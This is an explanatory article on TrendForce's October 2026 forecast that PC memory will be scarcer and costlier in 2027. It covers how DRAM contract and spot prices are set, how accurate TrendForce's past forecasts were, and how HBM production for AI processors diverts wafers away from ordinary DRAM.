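# TrendForce's October 2026 forecast of scarcer and costlier PC memory in 2027

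## What is PC memory, and how is its price set?

PC memory is the set of chips in a desktop or notebook computer that hold whatever the processor is currently using, such as the operating system, open programs and browser tabs. Almost all of it is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Between October 2025 and October 2026, the price of a basic PC memory chip nearly quadrupled, largely because chip makers put AI data centers first. On 21 October 2026 TrendForce, a market research company from Taipei, forecast that less memory would reach the PC market in 2027 and that it would cost more.

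A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in its own capacitor, according to the *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. For storage, a solid-state drive uses NAND flash, a slower type of chip that keeps its data without power. Opening a document copies it from storage into memory, and a PC with too little memory has to keep moving data to and from the drive, which slows it down. Memory and storage are easy to confuse because shops quote both in gigabytes. A notebook might have 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage.

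### The types of DRAM

Most desktops and many notebooks use memory modules, small circuit boards that plug into a slot. Desktop modules are called UDIMMs, and the shorter notebook modules are called SO-DIMMs. The current generation of memory is DDR5. The previous one, DDR4, is slower but still widely used. The two have different connectors and signals, so moving a computer from DDR4 to DDR5 normally means replacing the motherboard, and often the processor too. People therefore keep buying DDR4 long after chip makers have lost interest in it.

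Thin notebooks mostly use LPDDR, a low-power type developed for phones. Manufacturers usually solder it to the main board, so the buyer cannot add more later. Graphics cards use GDDR, a type built for speed and soldered close to the graphics processor.

Servers use registered memory modules, called RDIMMs. An extra chip on each module relays commands and addresses, which lets one processor work with far more memory than a desktop could, and additional DRAM lets the server correct errors. RDIMMs do not work in ordinary desktops, but they can use the same DDR5 chips as desktop modules, so a memory maker can decide quite late whether to supply servers or desktops.

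High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even less like PC memory. It is made of DRAM dies (bare chips) stacked vertically and placed beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) ranks HBM among the scarcest and most valuable kinds of memory. HBM also takes more silicon per gigabyte than other kinds.

All of these types start as DRAM wafers, most of which are made by Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Smaller producers include CXMT in China and Nanya and Winbond in Taiwan. Each maker decides which types of memory to put on its next wafers, so orders for AI memory compete directly with orders from laptop brands. Once a chip is finished, it can't be converted to another type, such as from graphics memory to notebook memory.

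### From the wafer to the shop

A DRAM factory spends months building many hundreds of identical chips, layer by layer, on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. The maker then tests the wafer, saws it into individual chips and packages the ones that work. The packaged chips reach PCs by two routes.

In the larger sales channel, PC brands such as Lenovo, HP and Dell, known as original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), negotiate directly with memory makers for chips or finished modules to put in new computers. Server makers and cloud providers (companies that run large data centers and rent out computing) buy in much the same way, but in quantities and at prices that a laptop brand may not be able to match.

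The other route is through module makers, such as Kingston and Adata, which buy chips, mount them on circuit boards and sell the finished modules. Hsu's *New Listed Company*, written for the Taiwan Stock Exchange, profiles Goldkey Technology of New Taipei City, which designs and makes memory products under its own brand, Neo Forza, and for other companies. Distributors supply such modules to shops and small PC builders. Big module makers buy directly from the chip makers, while smaller ones rely more on brokers and agents.

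DRAMeXchange estimates that 5% to 10% of DRAM output goes to this open market. The estimate is undated but probably old, because it counts output in 2-gigabit chips, which are far smaller than those in a new PC. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year* (2026) also describes such sales as a small fraction of the total. Anyone who buys a module to upgrade a PC therefore depends on a small market and comes after customers who have reserved their supply.

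### Contract, spot and retail prices

The contract price is what a large buyer agrees to pay a memory maker for a given quantity over a given period. Most companies fix it for two weeks to a month at a time, according to DRAMeXchange, while prices for phone memory come out quarterly. Buyers and makers negotiate these prices, which no exchange posts, and the talks can be slow. In autumn 2025, Samsung reportedly delayed its new contract prices from the end of October to the middle of November, according to PC Gamer's *Samsung and other memory manufacturers reportedly leave DDR5 buyers hanging*. A year later, 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, describes customers resisting proposed increases of 15% to 20%, which held up large orders.

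Each deal is confidential, so the published prices come from a survey. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* explains that its staff mainly ask PC makers about their purchases and memory makers about their sales, then publish only a high, a low and an average. In the table that TrendForce (2026) published on 30 September, prices for one common PC chip ranged from $23.50 to $35.50, with an average of $26.00, so some buyers paid about 50% more than others for the same part.

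The survey also leaves out special deals with a few strategic customers. That gap may be growing because large buyers increasingly sign long-term agreements, which reserve a maker's output, often for several years. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that these agreements make such buyers less dependent on the spot market. Some agreements also cap the price, and *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) gives those caps as one reason DRAM prices were likely to rise more slowly in the last quarter of 2026.

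The spot price is the price at which traders, distributors and module makers buy and sell chips from day to day. DRAMeXchange updates it three times a day, mainly from actual transactions. In a shortage, the spot price is normally higher than the contract price because buyers without a reserved supply have to bid for what is left. In a glut, it falls below the contract price as holders sell off their stock, sometimes at a loss.

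Spot prices react within hours to news, rumor and the amount of stock traders hold, whereas a contract price stays fixed until the next round of talks, so the two can diverge for weeks. In July 2019, spot prices rose 24% on average while the contract price of an 8 GB DDR4 module fell 10.5%, to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) attributes this to the spot market being too small to noticeably reduce the makers' large unsold stocks.

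Spot and contract prices diverged in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that DDR4 spot prices were falling for the first time in nearly a year, while TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) to rise another 58% to 63% in the second quarter. The two were diverging again in late November 2026, when TrendForce's *Press Center* (2026) reported that the spot price of a basic DDR4 chip had slipped to $42.71, still well above the contract price.

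Retail prices, which shops charge for a module or a kit of several, follow contract prices only indirectly. They include the module maker's costs, the distributor's and shop's margins, and tax. A shop with old stock can keep selling it cheaply for a while, or raise the price at once because the next delivery will cost more. Retail prices can therefore move before contract prices or after them. That same spring, the trade newspaper DigiTimes found that 32 GB DDR5 kits had fallen 27% in a month in Chinese sales channels. Laptop makers did not benefit from that drop because they buy under contract.

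### TrendForce and DRAMeXchange

TrendForce was founded in 2000. On the site of DRAMeXchange, its memory division, it says it has about 500,000 subscribers and covers semiconductors, displays, green energy and consumer devices. News reports around the world cite DRAMeXchange's prices, often simply as "the" DRAM price.

According to DRAMeXchange's *Market Intelligence*, the division's analysts also survey memory makers on their output, wafer starts (how many wafers a factory begins to process), stocks, yields and investment plans. On the demand side, they interview PC makers, contract manufacturers, spot traders and distributors. They use this information to estimate whether supply will cover demand, and therefore where prices are heading.

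DRAMeXchange has more than 50,000 clients, including company executives, purchasing staff and investors. The memory makers are also members, so many of the companies that supply the information use the results in their own negotiations. Sellers gain if the market expects higher prices, and buyers gain if it doesn't. Asking both sides offers some protection against slanted answers, but outsiders can't check how well it works.

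DRAMeXchange's *Membership* lists several levels of service at different prices. The cheaper ones give price histories and early notice of new contract prices. The more expensive ones include monthly price forecasts, estimates of supply relative to demand, and capacity figures for individual factories. TrendForce also sells single reports, such as the six-page *Server DRAM Price Surge*, which costs $2,000.

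A press release is free and much less detailed. It gives a finding, a few figures and a short explanation, usually without the data or assumptions behind them. A third product, TrendForce News, is a site that collects reports from other media. TrendForce's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) states that the site operates independently of the research team. Readers easily mix these products up. In October 2026, IT之家's *AI“吃内存”，DRAM四季度价格还要涨20%* (2026) attributed to TrendForce an estimate, drawn from various media reports, that DRAM contract prices would rise by about 20% in the fourth quarter. The research team's own forecast for conventional DRAM was a rise of 10% to 15%, which Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) had reported at the start of the month.

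### Contract prices from autumn 2025 to October 2026

PC memory prices are usually gauged by the price of a DDR4 chip, which cost $2.90 when DRAMeXchange began tracking it in June 2016. Its average contract price rose from $6.30 in September 2025 to $7.00 in October, Jang (2025) reported in *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM*. Makers were cutting DDR4 production in favor of DDR5, and PC brands were stockpiling what they could get. DRAM prices in general rose fastest in the first quarter of 2026, when TrendForce put the increase in conventional contract prices at 90% to 95%. By August the DDR4 chip cost $25, according to Sozinov's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*. It rose to $26.00 in September and $27.50 in October, nearly four times the price a year earlier.

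The October price of $27.50 has been widely reported, but not always accurately. It comes from DRAMeXchange, and 전 (2026), in *10월 D램 가격 5.7% 상승…낸드는 보합 전환*, identifies the chip as DDR4 8Gb (1Gx8), which stores 8 gigabits, or one gigabyte, as about a billion addresses of eight bits each. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, calls the price the nineteenth monthly record in a row. It was a record, but not the nineteenth in a row, because the October 2025 price of $7.00 was only the chip's highest since December 2018.

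Even nineteen consecutive increases is doubtful. Jang counted October 2025 as the seventh, which would make nineteen possible, but Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) counts November 2026 as the eighth in a row, so the price would have paused or dipped around March.

The chip price also doesn't translate directly into what a laptop maker pays. Eight of these chips make an 8 GB module, and at September's average price they would have cost $208. But the same TrendForce table listed a finished 8 GB DDR4 notebook module at $148, presumably because chips and modules go to different customers on different terms. The equivalent DDR5 module cost $133, so DDR4 was now more expensive than its faster successor.

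DDR4 is an extreme case, but the price rise extended well beyond it. The research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

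## What did TrendForce forecast in October 2026, and how good is its record?

TrendForce sells the October forecast as report RP261021BP, dated 21 October 2026. Most people know it only from short news items. The Russian site 3DNews covered it on 22 October, and the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 followed on 23 October with *PC玩家又挨一刀 内存涨价不算完* (2026). The report itself may also be short. It is dated a Wednesday, the day TrendForce usually issues its weekly market commentary, and the 22 July issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) is two pages long.

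### Less memory for PCs, at higher prices

According to 快科技, TrendForce expects the supply of DRAM to the PC market to shrink in 2027, and consumer memory to become scarcer and more expensive. In its fourth-quarter price forecast three weeks earlier, which Evertiq reported on 2 October, TrendForce had said only that PC supply could decline as makers moved more capacity to servers.

TrendForce already expected DRAM contract prices to rise through 2027 in a January 2026 market forecast, which the trade site EMSNow carried. The main change in October was that TrendForce now expected PC supply to fall, having earlier described a fall as only possible.

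快科技 gives no figure for that fall or for the 2027 price rise. However, TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits*, a July 2026 report, forecast that total bit supply (all the memory capacity that makers produce) would grow by 24% in 2027. For PC supply to fall in such a year, the PC market's share of all bits would have to shrink by about a fifth, for example from 20% to 16%. Even a small fall in PC supply would therefore mean that makers had shifted a lot of production to other customers.

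Han (2026) reported a much larger figure in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, published by DigiTimes on 27 October. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters. This estimate isn't TrendForce's, and it isn't specific to PCs. If TrendForce was right to expect total output to grow, the figure can hardly refer to that either. Han describes makers restricting their shipments, so the sources may have meant the memory left for customers without long-term agreements.

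快科技 reports that TrendForce expects only limited growth in capacity until a new wave of factories starts production in 2029. But TrendForce noted in its July bulletin that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all bringing new factories into use, and the 24% growth forecast for 2027 relies partly on them. So 2029 is probably when TrendForce expects new factories to add a lot of capacity, rather than when the first one opens.

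Memory prices could ease sooner than that. By late November, TrendForce expected them to stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026).

### What the news coverage added

快科技's article does not attribute some of its most striking details to TrendForce, and they read like the outlet's own commentary. For example, the outlet says graphics cards for AI workstations use the same GDDR chips as consumer cards but three times as many, and it expects that amount to keep growing as AI models get larger.

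Another concerns small desktop machines for running AI models, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark and computers based on AMD's Strix Halo processor. 快科技 calculates that one holds as much memory as eight ordinary notebooks, and it uses the same LPDDR chips. The arithmetic is right for a machine with 128 GB and notebooks with 16 GB. But the effect on notebook buyers depends on how many of these machines people buy, and the article gives no sales figures. If manufacturers sold one for every hundred notebooks, the AI machines would need 8% as much memory as the notebooks; at one for every thousand, they would need 0.8%, too little for notebook buyers to notice.

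Finally, 快科技 argues that high prices made companies put off replacing their computers in 2026, but that they can't do so forever. It expects the delayed orders to arrive in 2027 or 2028, when there won't be enough memory to fill them.

A rebound may happen eventually, but the research firm IDC predicts that PC shipments will fall by another 11.2% in 2027, according to La Rocco's *Speicherkrise*. Meanwhile, Evertiq reported that PC brands were buying memory aggressively, rather than postponing purchases, because they expected it to be scarce in 2027. Those purchases made memory scarcer in 2026, but they also leave the brands with stock to use when supply falls.

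### Where HBM comes in

快科技 doesn't mention HBM and gives a simpler explanation. It says prices rose in 2026 because AI data centers had the money to buy large quantities of DRAM and flash, and the makers sold to the highest bidder.

The link to HBM comes from TrendForce's earlier publications. In October 2025 it named how makers divided capacity between DDR5 and HBM as a key variable for the memory market. In its July 2026 report, it expected HBM to take a growing share of DRAM wafers in 2027 and severely crowd out conventional server memory. The bulletin of 22 July added that SOCAMM, a compact server module built from LPDDR chips, was also using up wafers. A week later, in DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), TrendForce again listed HBM among the reasons DRAM would stay scarce, along with strong demand for AI servers.

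TrendForce also publishes short abstracts of its paid reports in its *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* (2026). In the abstract of its 30 September bulletin, it wrote that HBM was squeezing production capacity and keeping supply tight across all uses, forcing PC, phone and module makers to change specifications or build up stocks.

But in the abstract of its contract price report, published the same day, TrendForce attributed "severe PC DRAM shortages" more broadly to Korean and Taiwanese makers shifting capacity to server applications. The two explanations are consistent if makers first move wafers from server memory to HBM, then shift capacity from PC memory to server memory to make up for the loss.

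PCs would then be the last to get memory. If HBM orders fell, memory makers would have spare wafers, but they would probably use them for server customers first.

### The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026

快科技 also writes that TrendForce had predicted memory prices would rise 15% to 20% by the end of the year. But TrendForce forecast a rise of 10% to 15% for PC memory and 15% to 20% for NAND flash, so the outlet may have taken the wrong line from the table.

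The table that Evertiq reproduced also gives 15% to 20% for all DRAM, including HBM. That average is at least as likely a source as the flash forecast, because the Chinese article uses the word 内存, which normally means working memory rather than storage.

A laptop maker that paid September's average contract price of $133 for an 8 GB DDR5 notebook module would pay between $146 and $153 under the conventional DRAM forecast, and up to $160 under the higher forecast.

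TrendForce estimated that conventional DRAM prices rose 13% to 18% in the third quarter. It expected a smaller rise in the fourth, partly because prices had already gone up so much. HBM had held down the increase in the overall DRAM average in the third quarter, but TrendForce expected it to add to the increase in the fourth.

TrendForce had already raised this forecast for fourth-quarter contract prices once, on 23 September, because cloud providers were buying so much. Two weeks later, it reported that contract prices were losing momentum. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce still kept its forecast of 10% to 15% at an event in Seoul on 18 November and predicted smaller rises for 2027.

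The early evidence is compatible with that range. Han reported in late October that price growth had slowed sharply. If the basic DDR4 chip cost no more in July than in August, its October price was at least 8% above the third-quarter average, with two months of the quarter left. However, one chip is a poor guide to the whole market.

### How earlier price forecasts turned out

TrendForce's forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 were much too low at first. It expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 8% to 13%. At the end of October, a month into the quarter, it raised the forecast to 18% to 23% and warned that another increase would probably be needed, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*.

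Revenue suggests that the warning was justified. DRAM makers' sales grew by 29.4% that quarter, to $53.58 billion, which TrendForce attributes to a sharp increase in conventional contract prices in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Revenue is an indirect check because it also depends on shipments and includes HBM. But if prices had risen by only 13%, the top of the original range, makers would have had to ship almost 15% more memory than in the previous quarter. That is unlikely because, according to TrendForce, buyers were struggling to secure supply. Even with a price rise of 23%, makers would have had to ship 5% more.

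The same release was more accurate about the longer trend. In DRAMeXchange's copy, TrendForce predicted that DDR5 contract prices would rise throughout 2026, especially in the first half. Conventional DRAM prices overall rose in both halves, but much more in the first.

The second-quarter forecast of a 58% to 63% rise in conventional DRAM prices may have been slightly too high. TrendForce later found that the average price of server DRAM rose 53% to 58% that quarter. Server DRAM is only part of conventional DRAM, though, and prices of other types may have risen more. Server DRAM revenue grew 53%, to $75.58 billion, so makers shipped about the same amount as before or slightly less.

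In early October, TrendForce estimated that the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, had risen by 8% to 13% in the third quarter. Evertiq later reported in *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) that revenue had risen 24.5% that quarter, to more than $192 billion. So either makers shipped at least 10% more memory than in the second quarter, or prices rose faster than TrendForce had estimated.

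Most of these results also come from TrendForce, so the company is partly assessing its own forecasts. However, its revenue figures imply that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 364% higher than a year earlier, close to the 369% from Counterpoint, an outside source.

### The size of the market

TrendForce's largest revisions were to its forecasts of total memory sales, which cover both DRAM and flash. In May 2026 it raised its estimate for 2026 from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion, an increase of 61%. It raised its forecast for 2027 from $842.7 billion to more than $1.28 trillion.

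It attributed this to a change in how people use AI. A chatbot may answer a question in one go, but an AI agent working through a task sends the model one request after another. The data center meanwhile has to keep more intermediate results in memory, so demand for memory grows even if models don't get larger.

The original forecast for 2026 was clearly too low. DRAM revenue in the second and third quarters alone was about $346 billion. Even if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, and first-quarter revenue was no higher than in the last quarter of 2025, although prices nearly doubled between those two quarters, DRAM revenue for the year would be about $592 billion. That is more than TrendForce originally expected from DRAM and flash together. The revised estimate is harder to judge until the fourth-quarter and flash results are in.

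TrendForce raised its forecast for the 2027 market because it now expected the year to start from a much higher level. The growth rate implied for 2027 fell from 53% in the old figures to 44% in the new ones. TrendForce measures the market in dollars, so much of the increase in its forecast reflects higher prices rather than more memory.

### Notebook sales

TrendForce was too optimistic about PCs. It first expected notebook shipments to grow by 1.7% in 2026. *Rising Memory Prices Weigh on Consumer Markets* revised this to a fall of 2.4%, and TrendForce later predicted a fall of 5.4%. It also changed its forecast for monitor sales from slight growth to slight decline, since people who don't buy a PC are less likely to need a new screen.

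Even the third notebook forecast was probably too high. La Rocco reported in December that IDC now expects shipments of all PCs, including desktops, to fall 13.9% from 2025 to 2026.

TrendForce also blamed a shortage of processors, which chip factories could not make fast enough, for another cut to its notebook forecasts (*DRAM Market Bulletin*, 1 April 2026). By the end of September, it reported that processors had become easier to get and that PC shipments had improved. A notebook forecast could therefore have been wrong even if it was based on a correct forecast of memory prices.

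### What the errors have in common

TrendForce underestimated the shortage each time, with the possible exception of the second quarter of 2026. Prices and memory sales rose more than it had first expected, and PC sales fell more. This record might suggest that PC buyers should expect a worse 2027 than TrendForce forecasts.

The record is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because all these revisions date from a single boom and reflect much the same mistake. Cloud providers kept ordering more memory than expected. A forecaster slow to recognize how strong a boom is may also be slow to notice when it ends, and would then predict prices that are too high.

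In October there were some reasons to think demand might weaken. On 16 October, TrendForce forecast that memory would make up more than 60% of the big American and Chinese cloud providers' capital spending in 2027. It expected them to respond by moving less urgent data to cheaper kinds of memory and by letting several servers share a pool of memory. Any savings would reduce the amount of memory they need to take from the PC market.

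## How does making HBM reduce the supply of ordinary memory?

A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of DDR5. A memory maker that moves a wafer from DDR5 to HBM therefore gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. This matters to PC buyers because HBM already takes about a fifth of the wafers that the three largest makers process, and TrendForce expects that share to reach 30% by the end of 2027.

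### Why HBM needs more silicon

The threefold figure comes from Micron, which explained it at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Micron was comparing DDR5 with HBM3E, the generation that HBM4 is now replacing. Micron attributed the difference to the chips' design, their packaging and the difficulty of making them.

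HBM's design favors speed over capacity. A DRAM die is divided into banks, blocks of memory cells that can work independently. A typical DDR5 chip has 32 banks, while an HBM3E die has 128 and an HBM4 die has 256, so the processor can read from many places at once. But every bank needs its own circuits for selecting and reading cells, and those circuits take up space without storing anything. An HBM die is therefore larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and fewer fit on a wafer. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025) links these larger dies to DRAM's growing share of all semiconductor wafers, which it forecasts will rise from 16% in 2025 to nearly 21% by 2030.

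The vertical connections also take up space. The dies in a stack exchange data through metal-filled holes in the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and memory cells can't occupy the holes or the area right next to them. A base die at the bottom of the stack passes data between the processor and the DRAM above. It has about 1,000 data connections to the processor in HBM3E and about 2,000 in HBM4, whereas a desktop memory module has 64.

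Makers also lose some dies after the wafer is finished, when they grind the dies thin, stack eight or twelve of them on a base die, bond them and test the result. One bad die or bond can ruin the whole stack, including its good dies. If each die had a 99% chance of surviving, 89% of twelve-die stacks would work. At 97%, only 69% would. Makers don't publish their real losses. They can reduce them by testing dies before stacking and repairing some faults, but taller stacks are riskier, and heat adds to the risk because the package's materials expand by different amounts.

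HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to the Micron executive Manish Bhatia, whom S&P Global (2026) cited in a June research note. An investor's forum notes on an earlier Micron call, *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, give a ratio of 3 to 1 for HBM3E and more than 4 to 1 for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. The notes are a weak source, but they are consistent with what Bhatia described.

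### HBM's share of wafers and of memory

TrendForce's estimates provide a separate check on Micron's ratio. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026) gives the share of the three largest makers' DRAM wafer input that goes to HBM, and the share of the bit supply that is HBM. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
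|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of wafer input at year-end | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of bit supply | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Wafer needed per HBM bit, relative to other DRAM | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In 2027, HBM is forecast to use 30% of DRAM wafers to make 13% of DRAM bits, while all other DRAM uses the remaining 70% of wafers to make 87% of the bits. HBM therefore needs about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM ((0.30 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.87) ≈ 2.9).

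That is a little less than Micron's ratio, probably because Micron compares HBM only with DDR5. Other DRAM includes older types such as DDR4, which store fewer bits per wafer and so reduce the gap with HBM.

The ratios are also approximate. TrendForce rounds its percentages, which could move each ratio by 0.2 or 0.3. The wafer shares are for the end of each year, while the bit shares may cover the whole year. If so, the 2027 bit share should be compared with the average wafer share during the year, about 26%, which lowers the ratio to roughly 2.4. In either case, HBM's share of wafers is far larger than its share of bits.

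A Samsung executive gave similar figures in September. HBM will take nearly 30% of DRAM makers' wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026). The executive's figures aren't fully independent support, because TrendForce tracks Samsung's output.

Each Rubin, Nvidia's current AI processor, carries 288 GB of HBM4. At a ratio of 2.9, that takes as much wafer as 835 GB of other DRAM, enough for about 50 notebooks with 16 GB each. Nvidia sells most of these processors in racks of 72. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 racks a month. The HBM in 1,000 racks uses about as much wafer as the memory in 3.7 million such notebooks.

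### How much ordinary memory is lost

TrendForce estimates that 78% of the three makers' wafers will be for DRAM other than HBM at the end of 2026, and 70% a year later. If the makers start 100 wafers at both times, the number for other DRAM falls from 78 to 70, a drop of about 10%. To keep it at 78, they would have to start about 111 wafers, an increase of about 11%. Whether they can do so depends mostly on new factories.

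Makers can get as much memory from fewer wafers because they keep shrinking the memory cells and fitting more bits on each wafer. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on a June 2025 call that the company's newest process, 1-gamma, stores 30% more bits in the same area than the previous one (MarketBeat, 2025). A maker that moved half of its wafers to such a process would get about 15% more memory from the same number of wafers. The gain takes time because the maker has to change equipment and get the new process working reliably.

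SK hynix is making a similar move to a process it calls 1c. DRAMeXchange noted in July that makers were also switching production lines between products less often in 2026, because each switch loses some output.

TrendForce's forecasts imply that the supply of ordinary memory will grow in 2027. If total bit supply rises by 24% and HBM's share of it grows from 9% to 13%, as forecast, the supply of all other DRAM will still grow by almost 19%. HBM alone therefore can't explain a fall in the supply of PC memory.

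The same forecasts aren't quite consistent about HBM. If total supply grew 24% and HBM's share rose from 9% to 13%, the supply of HBM would grow 79%. But in August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecast that HBM shipments would grow 50% to 60%. Rounding explains much of the gap, and TrendForce may also have lowered its expectations over the summer. If HBM grew 55%, the supply of other DRAM would grow about 21%, which makes little difference to the argument.

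HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory mainly in comparison with what makers could have produced instead. If they used all their 2027 wafers for other DRAM, they would make about 43% more of it. This figure overstates the reduction, because makers would not have built so much capacity without AI orders. SK hynix, for example, is raising output at its new M15X factory in Cheongju to supply more HBM4.

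### Why makers use wafers for HBM when DDR5 earns more

However, HBM wasn't the most profitable use of a wafer in 2026. TrendForce used die size, yield and price per gigabit to estimate the revenue from each type of wafer. In the first quarter of 2026, wafers for 64 GB DDR5 server modules overtook HBM wafers in both revenue and profit. A maker trying to maximize profit that quarter should have made less HBM.

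As a rough rule, a gigabyte of HBM has to sell for about three times as much as a gigabyte of DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer. In the second quarter of 2025 it sold for more than four times as much, according to the TrendForce release that I-Connect007 carried, so HBM brought in more revenue per wafer. DDR5 prices then rose sharply, while HBM prices did not.

Memory makers and their customers usually agree HBM prices a year at a time. Nvidia opened the talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power (TrendForce, *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, 2025), and the early prices were low. Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. When conventional DRAM prices nearly doubled in the following quarter, the makers had already promised much of their HBM at the old prices.

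By the autumn, HBM cost less per gigabyte than notebook memory. TrendForce puts HBM's average 2026 price at $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13.40 per gigabyte. An 8 GB DDR5 notebook module cost $133 in September, or about $16.60 per gigabyte, although that includes the circuit board and assembly.

Some makers responded by moving capacity back to DDR5 in late 2025, but they had contracts to fulfill and reasons to keep their HBM customers. An AI processor can't run without HBM, and every server built around one also needs a lot of ordinary DRAM. If the makers supplied Nvidia with too little HBM, they would risk losing some of the demand that had made DDR5 so profitable. In June, TrendForce similarly described HBM as supporting demand for server modules and other types of DRAM.

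DDR5 also gave the makers a strong position in the talks for 2027, because they could threaten to use their wafers for it instead of HBM. Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, described the DDR5 boom in July as leverage for higher HBM4 prices. TrendForce expected the makers to base the number of wafers they gave HBM on the prices they obtained, so HBM's 30% share was uncertain.

Talks on 2027 HBM contracts had stalled by early June because makers wanted a wafer of HBM to earn as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026). SK hynix said on 28 October that it had agreed 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, expected the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly, according to 박's *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치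 반영* (2026).

### HBM prices in 2027

SK hynix didn't publish the new prices, and estimates of the increase varied widely. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought HBM prices could more than double. In August, *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (TrendForce, 2026), from TrendForce's separate news site, reported lower forecasts, including one of about 79% from the bank UBS and another of just over 50%.

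TrendForce's forecasts are among the highest. At the end of September, its analysts raised their forecast for the increase in 2027 HBM prices to 121%. In November they put it at 122%, which would raise the average price from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The November forecast deserves more weight than those from the summer because SK hynix had completed its talks by then.

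Part of the increase comes from customers switching to HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E. SK hynix expected HBM4 to become its main HBM product in the fourth quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. At those prices, the 288 GB in one Rubin processor would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

Even so, a wafer of HBM may remain less valuable than a wafer of DDR5. For the two to be equally valuable, HBM would have to sell for three times as much per gigabyte. The 2027 average of $3.70 per gigabit, or $29.60 per gigabyte, is only 1.8 times September's price for DDR5 notebook memory. The top of the HBM4 range is 2.6 times the September price, and DDR5 prices have risen since. This fits Kim's forecast that the gap would narrow but not close.

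Large buyers are accepting the increases because they can't get enough memory otherwise. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and that Nvidia named multi-year memory contracts as a main cause. The total also covers other parts and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, since it can't easily pass higher costs on to customers who have already agreed a price.

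Higher HBM prices can hurt PC buyers because memory makers then sacrifice less by producing HBM and have less reason to move those wafers back to DDR5.

### How scarce DRAM is changing Nvidia's plans

The competition for wafers also limits HBM. In August 2026, TrendForce reported that the DRAM shortage was leading Nvidia to consider less memory for Rubin Ultra, the processor it plans to launch in the second half of 2027. Memory makers would have a limited number of wafers to spare for HBM, and it was uncertain whether twelve-die HBM4E stacks would pass their tests in time or whether enough of them would work.

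Nvidia had planned to use those stacks since 2025. From the third quarter of 2026 it also evaluated eight-die stacks of HBM4E and both heights of HBM4. TrendForce expected Nvidia to choose shorter stacks if it had to compromise, because its priority was speed. HBM4E could carry 14 to 16 gigabits per second on each connection, while an improved HBM4 might carry 11 or 12. Removing dies reduces capacity but doesn't change the number of connections to the processor.

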